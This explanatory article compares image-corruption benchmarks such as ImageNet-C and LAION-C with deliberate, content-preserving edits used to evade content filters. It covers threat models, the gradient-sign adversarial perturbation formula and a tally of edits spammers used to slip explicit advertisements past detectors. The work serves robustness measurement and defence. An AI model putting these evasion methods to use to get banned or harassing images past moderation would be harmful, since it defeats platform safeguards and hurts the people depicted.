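# Robustness benchmarks for deliberate, content-preserving image edits, compared with image corruption benchmarks

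## What makes an image edit deliberate and content-preserving?

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows. Online platforms use classifiers to block prohibited images from being uploaded. A robustness benchmark measures how often a classifier still returns the right label after a picture has changed, whether by accident or because someone wanted to make the classifier fail.

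An image edit is deliberate if someone makes it to cause a classifier to err, and content-preserving if people can still recognise what the image shows. Grain in a photograph of a dog taken in poor light is not deliberate, because it comes from random sensor noise. By contrast, someone with a copy of the classifier can calculate a tiny adjustment to every pixel that changes the predicted label but that no viewer can see. A deliberate edit can also be visible. If a platform banned pictures of dogs, an uploader might lay a pattern of coloured shapes over the photograph. Anyone could tell that the image had been altered, but the edit would serve the uploader's purpose as long as people could still see the dog and the filter failed to detect it.

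The grain is a corruption: a change that imitates an accident of capture, storage or transmission and is made without regard to the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) traces Gaussian noise to low light and impulse noise (stray coloured specks) to bit errors, and its test set, ImageNet-C, imitates both. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known example of the invisible adjustment. Shifting a photograph's pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, made GoogLeNet, a Google classifier, relabel it. The overlay is an obfuscation, a visible edit that keeps the content and is meant to make a classifier fail. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues,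 2023) builds a benchmark from such edits.

An edit is deliberate when somebody chooses it for its effect on the classifier, so the same edit can be accidental or deliberate. ImageNet-C includes impulse noise as an accidental corruption, but Hendrycks and Dietterich also cite researchers who used it in 2017 to break Google's Cloud Vision service. The distinction matters for measurement because accidents occur with some natural frequency, whereas a person who finds an edit that works will keep using it.

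### Training and testing a classifier

Many of these tests start from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's top answer matches the label. Developers train a model on one set of photographs and test it on another. During training, they commonly crop and mirror the photographs at random so that the model learns to ignore these changes and, for example, treats a dog facing left like a dog facing right. Altering training images for this purpose is called augmentation.

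Adversarial training uses harsher perturbations, which the developer computes to make the model fail. Goodfellow and colleagues found that augmentation with random noise is a poor substitute in experiments on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarially perturbed images. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same maximum size left it between 86% and 90%, depending on the kind of noise.

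### What an attacker is free to do

A model that is robust against one attacker may not be robust against another, so any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised papers on defences for mostly leaving this vague. They said a threat model has to specify whether the attacker needs one particular wrong label or any wrong label. It also has to specify whether the attacker can read the model's internals (the whitebox setting) or can only submit inputs and see the outputs (the blackbox setting), perhaps a limited number of times. Finally, it has to specify which inputs the attacker may submit, and here they distinguish five action spaces.

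| Action space | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Alter a given image so slightly that no person can detect it | The computed adjustment to the dog photograph |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Alter a given image in any way that leaves its content intact | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, cropped or re-filmed from a television screen |
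| Non-suspicious input | Make any input that seems real to a person | A voicemail that sounds innocent but orders a home voice assistant to unlock a security system |
| Content-constrained input | Make any input that carries a certain payload | A spam picture, built from scratch around an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Make anything at all | Whatever will open the face lock of a stolen phone |

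A person who wants to get a particular picture past a filter uses content-preserving perturbations and has little reason to hide the edit. In the boxing example, the people who watch the illegal stream are on the attacker's side because they want to see the fight, and they will put up with a border or a bad crop. Gilmer and colleagues also describe someone who posts compromising pictures to harass the person in them. There the viewers are neither accomplices nor opponents, and the victim has to remain recognisable, but again the attacker has to fool only the filter and doesn't need to satisfy anyone who would object to a visible edit. Human review hardly changes this, since a moderator who opens the image sees the banned content whether or not the edit shows.

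The same authors looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. Their failure to find one in 2018 doesn't show that none exists. They also grant that a faint edit is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But they argue that an attacker who doesn't need subtlety will give it up as soon as it gets in the way.

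An attacker's freedom also depends on whether the starting image is fixed. A troll who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a platform can choose which one to send, and so has the wider freedom of a content-constrained attacker. They may not need to edit anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary submits unaltered images until the classifier makes an ordinary mistake. A benchmark that edits a fixed set of photographs does not cover this attacker.

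The order in which the attacker and defender act also matters. If the attacker chooses a procedure without consulting the defender's model, the procedure defines a stable population of altered images that the defender can sample and train on. A static benchmark has this weakness because it uses one fixed set of altered images for every model. In an adaptive attack, the edit depends on the responses or internals of the model under test, so the population changes whenever the model does. As a partial remedy, Gilmer and colleagues proposed keeping some families of transformations out of training and testing on those, to stand in for edits the defender has not yet seen.

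### Norm-bounded perturbations

Much of the research on adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err) has nevertheless dealt with changes too small to see. Write an image as a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value at each pixel, and the change as a list $\delta$ of the same length. The altered image is $x + \delta$, and the perturbation is norm-bounded if

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon .$$

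Here $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget and $p$ determines how to measure the size of the edit. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes the usual choices. With $p = 0$, the measure is the number of values that differ; with $p = 2$, it is ordinary straight-line distance; with $p = \infty$, it is the largest change to any single value. A common budget for small colour photographs is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ with $p = \infty$, so no colour value changes by more than eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

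Goodfellow and colleagues computed their perturbation in a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

$J$ is the training loss, which rises as a model with parameters $\theta$ does worse on the correct label $y$. Its gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss, and the method moves each value by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. They explain the damage with a simple model that computes a weighted sum of $n$ input values. If the weights have average size $m$ and every step has the same sign as its weight, the sum changes by $\varepsilon m n$. Although $\varepsilon$ is tiny, $n$ is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise is as likely to raise the sum as to lower it, so its expected effect is zero. With weights of equal size, the computed change moves the sum about 390 times as far (the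 square root of $n$) as a typical random one.

The bound is popular partly because it is easy to check, but it doesn't reliably track what people see. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that a slightly rotated image looks much the same to a person, yet nearly every pixel value may have changed, so the norm of the change is large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best model within the 8/255 bound on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and showed people the images that had fooled it. They estimate that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, such as a horse that no longer looks like one. Their human study was small, and the model had been through adversarial training, which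 tends to make attacks on it more confusing to people. Still, the evidence is enough to show that meeting a norm bound and preserving content don't imply each other.

### Three ways to count accuracy

Let $f$ be the classifier and $(x, y)$ an image with its correct label, drawn from a population $D$. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over a set $C$ of changes, each weighted by how often it occurs:

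$$A_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big].$$

In words: pick an image at random, pick a change at random, and ask how often the classifier is right. Worst-case accuracy over a fixed list $T$ of edits is stricter:

$$A_{\text{list}} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(t(x)) = y \ \text{ for every } t \in T\big).$$

An image now counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every edit on the list. Stimberg and colleagues use this rule to simulate people who try several obfuscations and keep whichever one works. When the attacker searches against the model, the quantity becomes

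$$A_{\text{search}} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(s_f(x,y)) = y\big),$$

where $s_f(x,y)$ is the altered image that the search returns after consulting $f$. A benchmark can prepare the images for the average and the list in advance. The search has to make new ones for each model.

Four images and two edits are enough to separate the average from the worst case.

| Image | With stripes | Rotated | Correct under both |
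|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | correct | correct | yes |
| Boat | correct | correct | yes |
| Bird | wrong | correct | no |
| Car | correct | wrong | no |

The classifier is right in six of eight trials, an average accuracy of 75%. It classifies only the dog and the boat correctly under both edits, so worst-case accuracy is 50%. The attacker achieves this by choosing stripes for the bird and rotation for the car. Using either edit on all the images would leave accuracy at 75%. If both errors had been on the bird, the average and the worst case would both be 75%, so the average does not determine the worst case. Three edits that each leave accuracy at 80% can produce a worst case anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how much their failures overlap.

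Deliberately chosen edits can lower accuracy much more than random ones. Engstrom and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier with 75.96% accuracy on unedited photographs, allowing rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width or height. One random rotation and shift per image lowered accuracy to 63.39%. Using the most damaging of ten random tries per image lowered it to 47.83%, and using the most damaging of 775 combinations on a grid lowered it to 31.42%. Accuracy was even lower when they added a black margin wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, so lost content at the edges does not explain the drop.

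They also ran a 200-step gradient search, which did little better than one random draw, leaving accuracy at 63.12%. The model's error has many small peaks as a function of angle and shift, and a gradient search gets stuck on them. $A_{\text{search}}$ therefore depends on the search as well as the classifier, and a high value may only mean that the attack was weak. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed norm-bounded defences that stronger attacks later showed to be less robust than first reported.

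*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) argues that the worst case is too harsh a standard because a few rare perturbations can decide the result, since an image counts as a failure if any one of the allowed changes succeeds against it. It proposes a measure that tolerates a small share of failures. This seems right for accidental changes, but whether it suits deliberate evasion depends on how many attempts the platform allows. Someone who can upload repeatedly will eventually find the rare edit that works, so the worst case describes their chances. If the platform bans uploaders at the first detected attempt, a possibility Gilmer and colleagues raise, the chances of someone who picks an edit blindly are much closer to the average case.

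### Who is looking, and for what

All three quantities are valid only if $y$ is still the correct label after the edit. When a deliberate edit can be any size, someone has to establish that the label still holds, and Gilmer and colleagues concede that no obvious function can decide whether a transformation preserves content. A neural network could judge similarity instead, but the benchmark is supposed to test neural networks.

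The alternative is to ask people. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for human studies of altered images, turn this into a definition. Let $h(x)$ be the label that human annotators most often give to image $x$. An edit that turns $x$ into $x'$ preserves the meaning if

$$h(x') = h(x),$$

that is, if the most common human answer stays the same. This is testable, though lenient. An edit that cut agreement on "dog" from 95% to 30% would pass, so long as no other label drew more votes.

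Their full definition of an adversarial image also requires that people rate it as at most 0.2 points more modified than an original on a five-point scale. An obfuscation does not have to meet this condition. Even attacks that aim to meet it seem to fall short. Fazlija and colleagues showed 346 people images from six methods that recolour or regenerate parts of a photograph, and none of the methods met the condition. The participants rated how modified each image looked, so their ratings don't establish whether they could still tell what it showed.

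The same edit could also preserve content for some viewers but not others. Fazlija and colleagues gave their participants a colour-vision test, because people who cannot see a colour change would overrate how well an attack hides it. In the three studies of recolouring attacks, 46 of the 322 people invited failed the test, although the recruitment service had already screened out those who described themselves as colour-blind. Viewing time matters too, since a subscriber who watches a whole boxing match can make out more through a bad picture than someone who scrolls past it.

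Whether an edit preserves content also depends on the labels used. ImageNet has over 100 breeds of dog, and a heavy overlay can hide the breed while leaving the animal easily recognizable as a dog. Stimberg and colleagues therefore score their models on 16 broad classes. When a photograph contains several objects, an attacker could claim success merely because the model switched from one valid label to another. To avoid this, Fazlija and colleagues assume that each image has exactly one correct label, and they selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that fit this assumption.

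Outside the laboratory, an edit preserves an image's content if viewers can still see what the evader needs them to see. For example, a harasser who posts a compromising photograph needs the victim to be recognisable, so blurring the face would defeat the purpose. The same blur would not matter to a troll who only wants to get a banned picture onto the site.

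## What do ImageNet-C and its variants measure?

ImageNet-C measures how often a classifier still names the right object after a common type of corruption is applied to a photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 types of corruption, grouped into four families, to the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which developers keep out of training.

| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate or do |
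|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | Poor light, the particle nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur | Bad focus, a patterned window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, an icy lens, haze, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Flat or harsh tones, stretched regions, an enlarged small picture, a compressed file |

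Each program runs at five severities, which gives 75 type-and-severity pairs and 3.75 million test images. The lowest severity can be barely noticeable, while the highest can severely degrade the image. If a corruption varies in real life, the program usually varies it too, so each photograph gets different fog, for example. The corrupted images are then fixed, so every model is tested on the same set.

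Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. They want to measure how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on, and earlier experiments had found that training a network on one type of blur did not make it robust to others. Developers may still crop and mirror training images or add distortions that are not in the test, such as uniform noise. ImageNet-C also provides four extra corruptions for tuning a model before the test, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changed colour saturation.

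### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, an early neural network for ImageNet, misclassifies 92.3% of photographs under impulse noise but only 56.5% under changed brightness, averaged over the five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

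$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average of the 15 results:

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c .$$

AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. An example with two corruptions and invented error rates shows what the division does.

| Corruption | AlexNet's errors, severities 1 to 5 | Sum | New model's errors, severities 1 to 5 | Sum | CE |
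|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 65, 75, 80, 85, 95% | 400 | 30, 40, 50, 55, 65% | 240 | 60% |
| Brightness | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60% | 250 | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50% | 200 | 80% |

The mCE is 70%, the average of 60% and 80%, although the new model's average error rate is 44%. The model has a lower average error rate under brightness (40%) than under fog (48%), yet brightness counts as its weaker result because AlexNet's error rate is also lower under brightness.

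A model can lower its mCE just by getting better at undamaged photographs. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative score, which replaces each error rate with its rise above the same network's error on clean images:

$$\text{Relative } \mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)} .$$

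Suppose in the example AlexNet misclassifies 35% of clean photographs and the new model misclassifies 20%. Fog raises the new model's error by 28 points and AlexNet's by 45, a ratio of 62%. Brightness raises them by 20 and 15 points, a ratio of 133%. The new model is more accurate in every condition, but the two ratios average about 98%, so by this measure corruption raises its error nearly as much as AlexNet's.

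Real networks showed a similar pattern. From AlexNet to the later ResNet-50, error on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative score rose slightly, to 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed. Larger networks with richer connections between layers did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%.

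Because mCE averages over many kinds of corruption, a fix for one kind can make the average worse. When Hendrycks and Dietterich first ran a standard denoising program on the images, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suggest that the program probably also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. The average also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. Images from a camera on a snowy road and compressed thumbnails on a website have very different mixtures of corruption, so a single mCE can't describe a model's performance on both.

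### ImageNet-P and unstable predictions

Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to test whether a classifier changes its answer when the picture has barely changed. It turns each photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames that change gradually. In one sequence the picture slides sideways a pixel at a time; in others it tilts, rotates or grows brighter. There are ten kinds of change, all milder than the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

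The measure is the flip probability, the share of neighbouring frames that get different labels. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, where $x_j^{(i)}$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$,

$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_j^{(i)}) \neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 neighbouring pairs, so three label changes give a flip probability of 10%. Frames with random noise don't follow on from one another, so for these the benchmark compares each noisy frame with the clean original. As with mCE, dividing by AlexNet's flip probability and averaging over the ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate.

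ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer for 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames as the picture changed in scale, although the changes were not designed to confuse it.

The formula doesn't use the correct label. A network that labels a dog as a boat in every frame gets a perfect score, so ImageNet-P measures consistency and needs to accompany a test of accuracy. Real networks can also be less accurate than others but more consistent. VGG-19, an older design, did worse than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C (an mCE of 88.9% against 84.7%) but was steadier on ImageNet-P (a mean flip rate of 66.9% against 72.8%).

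A training method can also make a model more stable under ordinary changes without making it resistant to strong attacks. Adversarial logit pairing was meant to stop norm-bounded attacks, but it had already failed against stronger attacks when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it. It still cut the mean flip probability by 41% on a version of ImageNet-P with smaller images.

### When training resembles the test

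Excluding the 15 corruptions from training is a weak safeguard, because a developer can still train on images that look like them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, first show this with a small experiment on motion blur. None of their networks trained on motion blur, but some trained on images made by overlaying shifted copies of a photograph, which looks a lot like blur. These networks did much better on the blurred test images than a network with ordinary training, while networks trained on colour changes did no better.

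To measure the resemblance, they take a network with only default training and record the activity of its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its final answer. Call this list $\phi(x)$ for an image $x$. An alteration $t$ gets a position in the same space, equal to the average shift it causes:

$$\Phi(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(t(x)) - \phi(x)\big].$$

Two alterations are close if they push images in a similar direction by a similar amount, even if the programs behind them have nothing in common. The distance from a training scheme to a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average position to the nearest of many alterations that the scheme produces:

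$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert \Phi(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[\Phi(c)] \big\rVert .$$

Here $A$ is a sample of the scheme's alterations and $c$ ranges over random versions of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues use the nearest alteration rather than the average one because a few similar examples in training can be enough to keep error on a corruption low. In a test that mixed impulse noise with motion blur during training, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

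They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 augmentation schemes, covering every combination of nine basic alterations. The distance predicted the error fairly well for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 would mean identical rankings), but poorly for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. So resemblance explains much of the benefit of augmentation, but not all.

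If a high score can come from resemblance, a fair check needs corruptions as unlike the old ones as possible. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new programs, including warps, blurs, noise, colour distortions and patterns that cover part of the picture, and kept them mild enough for people to recognise the image. They assembled many trial sets of ten and accepted only those on which a network with default training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They then ranked the programs by how much each added to a set's distance from ImageNet-C and used the top ten to make ImageNet-C-bar, written with a bar over the C. Its corruptions include a checkerboard, sparkles, concentric waves and the rippled light seen through water.

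If the difficulty level were not held constant, a worse score might only mean that the new set was harder. The figures below are average error rates, not divided by AlexNet's, for ResNet-50 networks that differ mainly in their augmentation.

| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (a learned mixture of standard alterations) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
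| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs repainted in other styles) | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| AugMix (several altered copies blended together) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise inside square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new set, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over default training, while Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. Patch Gaussian adds noise, and ImageNet-C includes a family of noise corruptions. AugMix uses a broader range of alterations, so one of them is more likely to resemble an unfamiliar corruption.

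Mintun and colleagues tested five other networks whose robustness came mainly from something besides augmentation, such as a different architecture or more training data. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and two did slightly worse. Resemblance between the augmentations and ImageNet-C's corruptions is therefore a likelier explanation than ImageNet-C-bar being harder for good networks.

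One of the new set's ten corruptions, a scattering of dark pixels, is conceptually close to impulse noise, although the distance measure seems not to have captured the similarity. Without that corruption and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, barely better than the 57.4% for default training. Results also vary widely within the set. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error rate under a single-frequency wave pattern from 79.0% to 48.0%, but under "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 74.3%. With so few corruptions in a test, changing one or two can change whether a method appears to help. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding some corruptions back for a final check, as with any other data.

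*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar et al., 2022) aims to make corruptions more realistic. ImageNet-C ignores the depth of a scene, so its fog doesn't depend on distance. Kar and colleagues use depth, which another network can estimate from a single picture. Their fog thickens with distance, and their focus blur leaves objects at the focus distance sharp. They simulate camera movement and lighting changes in a similar way. These corruptions imitate accidental damage better than ImageNet-C's do, but they still don't depend on the model being tested.

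### LAION-C and training on the web

Many later vision models were trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, including blurred and compressed ones. This makes the rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions hard to follow, even for developers who never saw the benchmark. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that such models may score well on ImageNet-C because they saw similar corruptions in training. They give three pieces of evidence, using LAION, a family of very large public collections of captioned web images.

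The most direct evidence comes from a search of LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, which easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed pictures like those in the test. This shows that the dataset contains such pictures, but not how common they are.

They also compared the collections using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart statistical summaries of the features a network extracts from each set of images are. The distance from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new benchmark.

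Their third argument is that strong models score high and close together on ImageNet-C but low and far apart on the new benchmark. This is the weakest argument of the three because they designed the new benchmark to be hard. They chose distortions that challenged the models of the time and set the top severity so that either people or a particular vision model could do no better than guess. Overall, there is good evidence that the training data of web-trained models included ImageNet-C's corruptions. It is still unclear how much of these models' high scores comes from this exposure and how much comes from better vision.

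LAION-C, the new benchmark, uses six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid.
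- Geometric shapes covers the image with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs over it.

Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five intensities to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and bottle, for a total of 131,040 images. They had first removed photographs that would fit two classes, such as a dog with a ball.

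They also tested 19 students, who sat in a darkened room, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials, and could earn a small bonus for accuracy. Each saw two of the six distortions, so only about six people judged each distortion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over intensities, for the students and two models. EVA-G is a large vision model trained partly to fill in hidden portions of images, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts pictures.

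| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

EVA-G had the highest overall score of any model listed. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods but only on ImageNet photographs scored 19.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model of the time, scored 50.2%. The results show that by 2024 the best models could match or beat people on distortions that were probably not in the models' training data. Only a few years earlier, people had been far ahead on tests of this kind. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't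 indicate how well the systems of 2026 perform.

The models' lead over people on LAION-C comes from the checkerboard and the two distortions that hide the object. Stickers, for example, cover about 66% of the object at the lowest intensity and 92% at the highest. Li and colleagues suspect that models then identify the class from the visible background, such as water around a boat. Models and people also tended to misclassify different images. Their agreement stayed below 0.5 on a scale where 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images and 0 means no more overlap than chance. A high score on LAION-C therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognizes objects the way people do.

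LAION-C is as vulnerable as ImageNet-C to training on the test distortions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-trained model on other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. This shows that most of the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify the class. But a LAION-C score measures robustness to unfamiliar distortions only as long as developers keep these six out of their training data.

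### VLM-RobustBench

In the tests described so far, the model labels an image. Vision-language models take an image and text and answer in words, so *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests them with multiple-choice questions about altered images. It uses 49 kinds of alteration. Forty-two have three severity levels, and seven, such as turning the image upside down or inverting its colours, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Besides the familiar noise, blur and weather effects, the alterations include rotations, masks over part of the image, watermarks, borders and overlaid text.

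They tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Their main results cover nine of the models, which answered without writing out any reasoning. They sampled questions from two existing tests, taking 869 from MMBench, which depends heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which contains harder academic problems.

Damage that looks bad to a person often had little effect on accuracy. On MMBench, the strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen3-VL models' accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 7.0. Stronger blur lowered it less, by 5.6 and then 4.1 points. The worst setting for every model was the strongest level of an operation that resamples the image, which lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that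 rearranging detail within and between small patches of the image does more harm than changing its tone because these models cut a picture into such patches before processing it.

Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. Some of this drop may come from incorrect answer keys, because Saxena and colleagues left the questions and answer keys unchanged, and these edits can change the correct answer to a question about an object's colour or position.

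They also compute an mCE, as ImageNet-C does, but with different reference models. On MMBench they divide by the errors of Gemma-3-12B, and Qwen3-VL-30B has the best score, 62.9%. Its closeness to ResNeXt-101's 62.2% on ImageNet-C is a coincidence, because the models, questions and denominators all differ. On MMMU-Pro they divide by the errors of Molmo2-8B, and InternVL3.5-14B, one of the weaker models on MMBench, has the best score, 85.0%.

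Part of that reversal may come from how little MMMU-Pro depends on the images. When Saxena and colleagues ran the questions without images, accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A model that barely uses the image loses little when the image is damaged, and Qwen3-VL-4B even did slightly better on the altered MMMU-Pro images than on the originals. The MMBench results are more relevant to image filtering.

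### Changes without an opponent

ImageNet-C and its successors all apply alterations that nobody chose to defeat the particular model under test, and their headline scores are averages, which can hide large differences between corruptions. Multiplying ResNet-50's published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives ResNet-50's actual error rates on ImageNet-C: about 32% under changed brightness, 77% under impulse noise and 61% on average over all 15 corruptions. Someone choosing among these corruptions to make ResNet-50 fail would always use impulse noise, and the model would misclassify about 77% of the images rather than 61%.

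The gap between the average and the most damaging change is even wider in VLM-RobustBench. On MMBench, the 133 settings removed an average of between 3.5% and 7.7% of the benefit that each model got from seeing the picture, while the strongest resampling removed about 66%. Saxena and colleagues call this kind of figure a "worst-case drop", but it is a more lenient measure than worst-case accuracy because they apply the same setting to every picture.

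LAION-C's geometric shapes look much like the deliberate overlay on the banned photograph of a dog, but Li and colleagues didn't need viewers to recognize the object, as an uploader does. The shapes hide 62% of the object at the lowest intensity and 93% at the highest. The average person could name the class in only 34% of trials, though people might do better with more than 2.5 seconds to look. Each picture got at most one human answer, so we can't check whether most viewers would still agree on what it shows. At the higher intensities, many of these pictures would probably be useless to someone trying to share them.

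Mintun and colleagues kept the corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar recognisable, but they did not choose them adversarially. They fixed their selection method before looking at how the different augmentations performed, so that they would not be picking corruptions to make those methods fail, whereas an evader would look for edits that cause failure. Whether a good score on any of these tests predicts robustness to obfuscations therefore has to be tested, and can't be inferred from how strange the images look.

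Mintun and colleagues warn that their method for finding unfamiliar corruptions could in principle help someone attack a content moderation system.

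## How do the edits people make to evade filters differ from corruptions?

Spammers alter pictures to evade filters and post them in public, where researchers can collect them. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) gathered 4,042,698 images posted in 2018 on two Chinese platforms that ban sexually explicit pictures, the forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. The collection contained 4,353 pornographic advertisements that at least one automatic detector missed, and most of them had visible alterations.

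Explicit advertisements edited to evade filters are hard to find because a filter that recognised them would already have removed them. The search therefore relied on two features advertisers can't give up. An advertisement needs contact details, so the search program kept only images with text or a QR code. The advertisement also has to stay attractive, so some of the explicit content must remain fairly clear. The program located each person in the image, cut out that region and ran a specially trained classifier on it. It then sent flagged images to four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those at least one missed.

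On 500 hand-labelled images, half of them obfuscated advertisements, the program found 212 of the 250 advertisements and wrongly flagged 21 other images, a precision of 91%. That precision doesn't apply to the full collection, where only about one image in 930 was a match, though Yuan, Tang and colleagues describe more than 4,000 of their finds as confirmed.

They sorted the edits into seven kinds. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in ImageNet-C.

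| Kind of edit | Images | Share | Nearest equivalent in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2,130 | 48.9% | Noise family |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% | None |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% | None |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% | Blur family |
| Colour change | 160 | 3.7% | Brightness and contrast, loosely |
| Texture laid over the picture | 132 | 3.0% | Frost, loosely |
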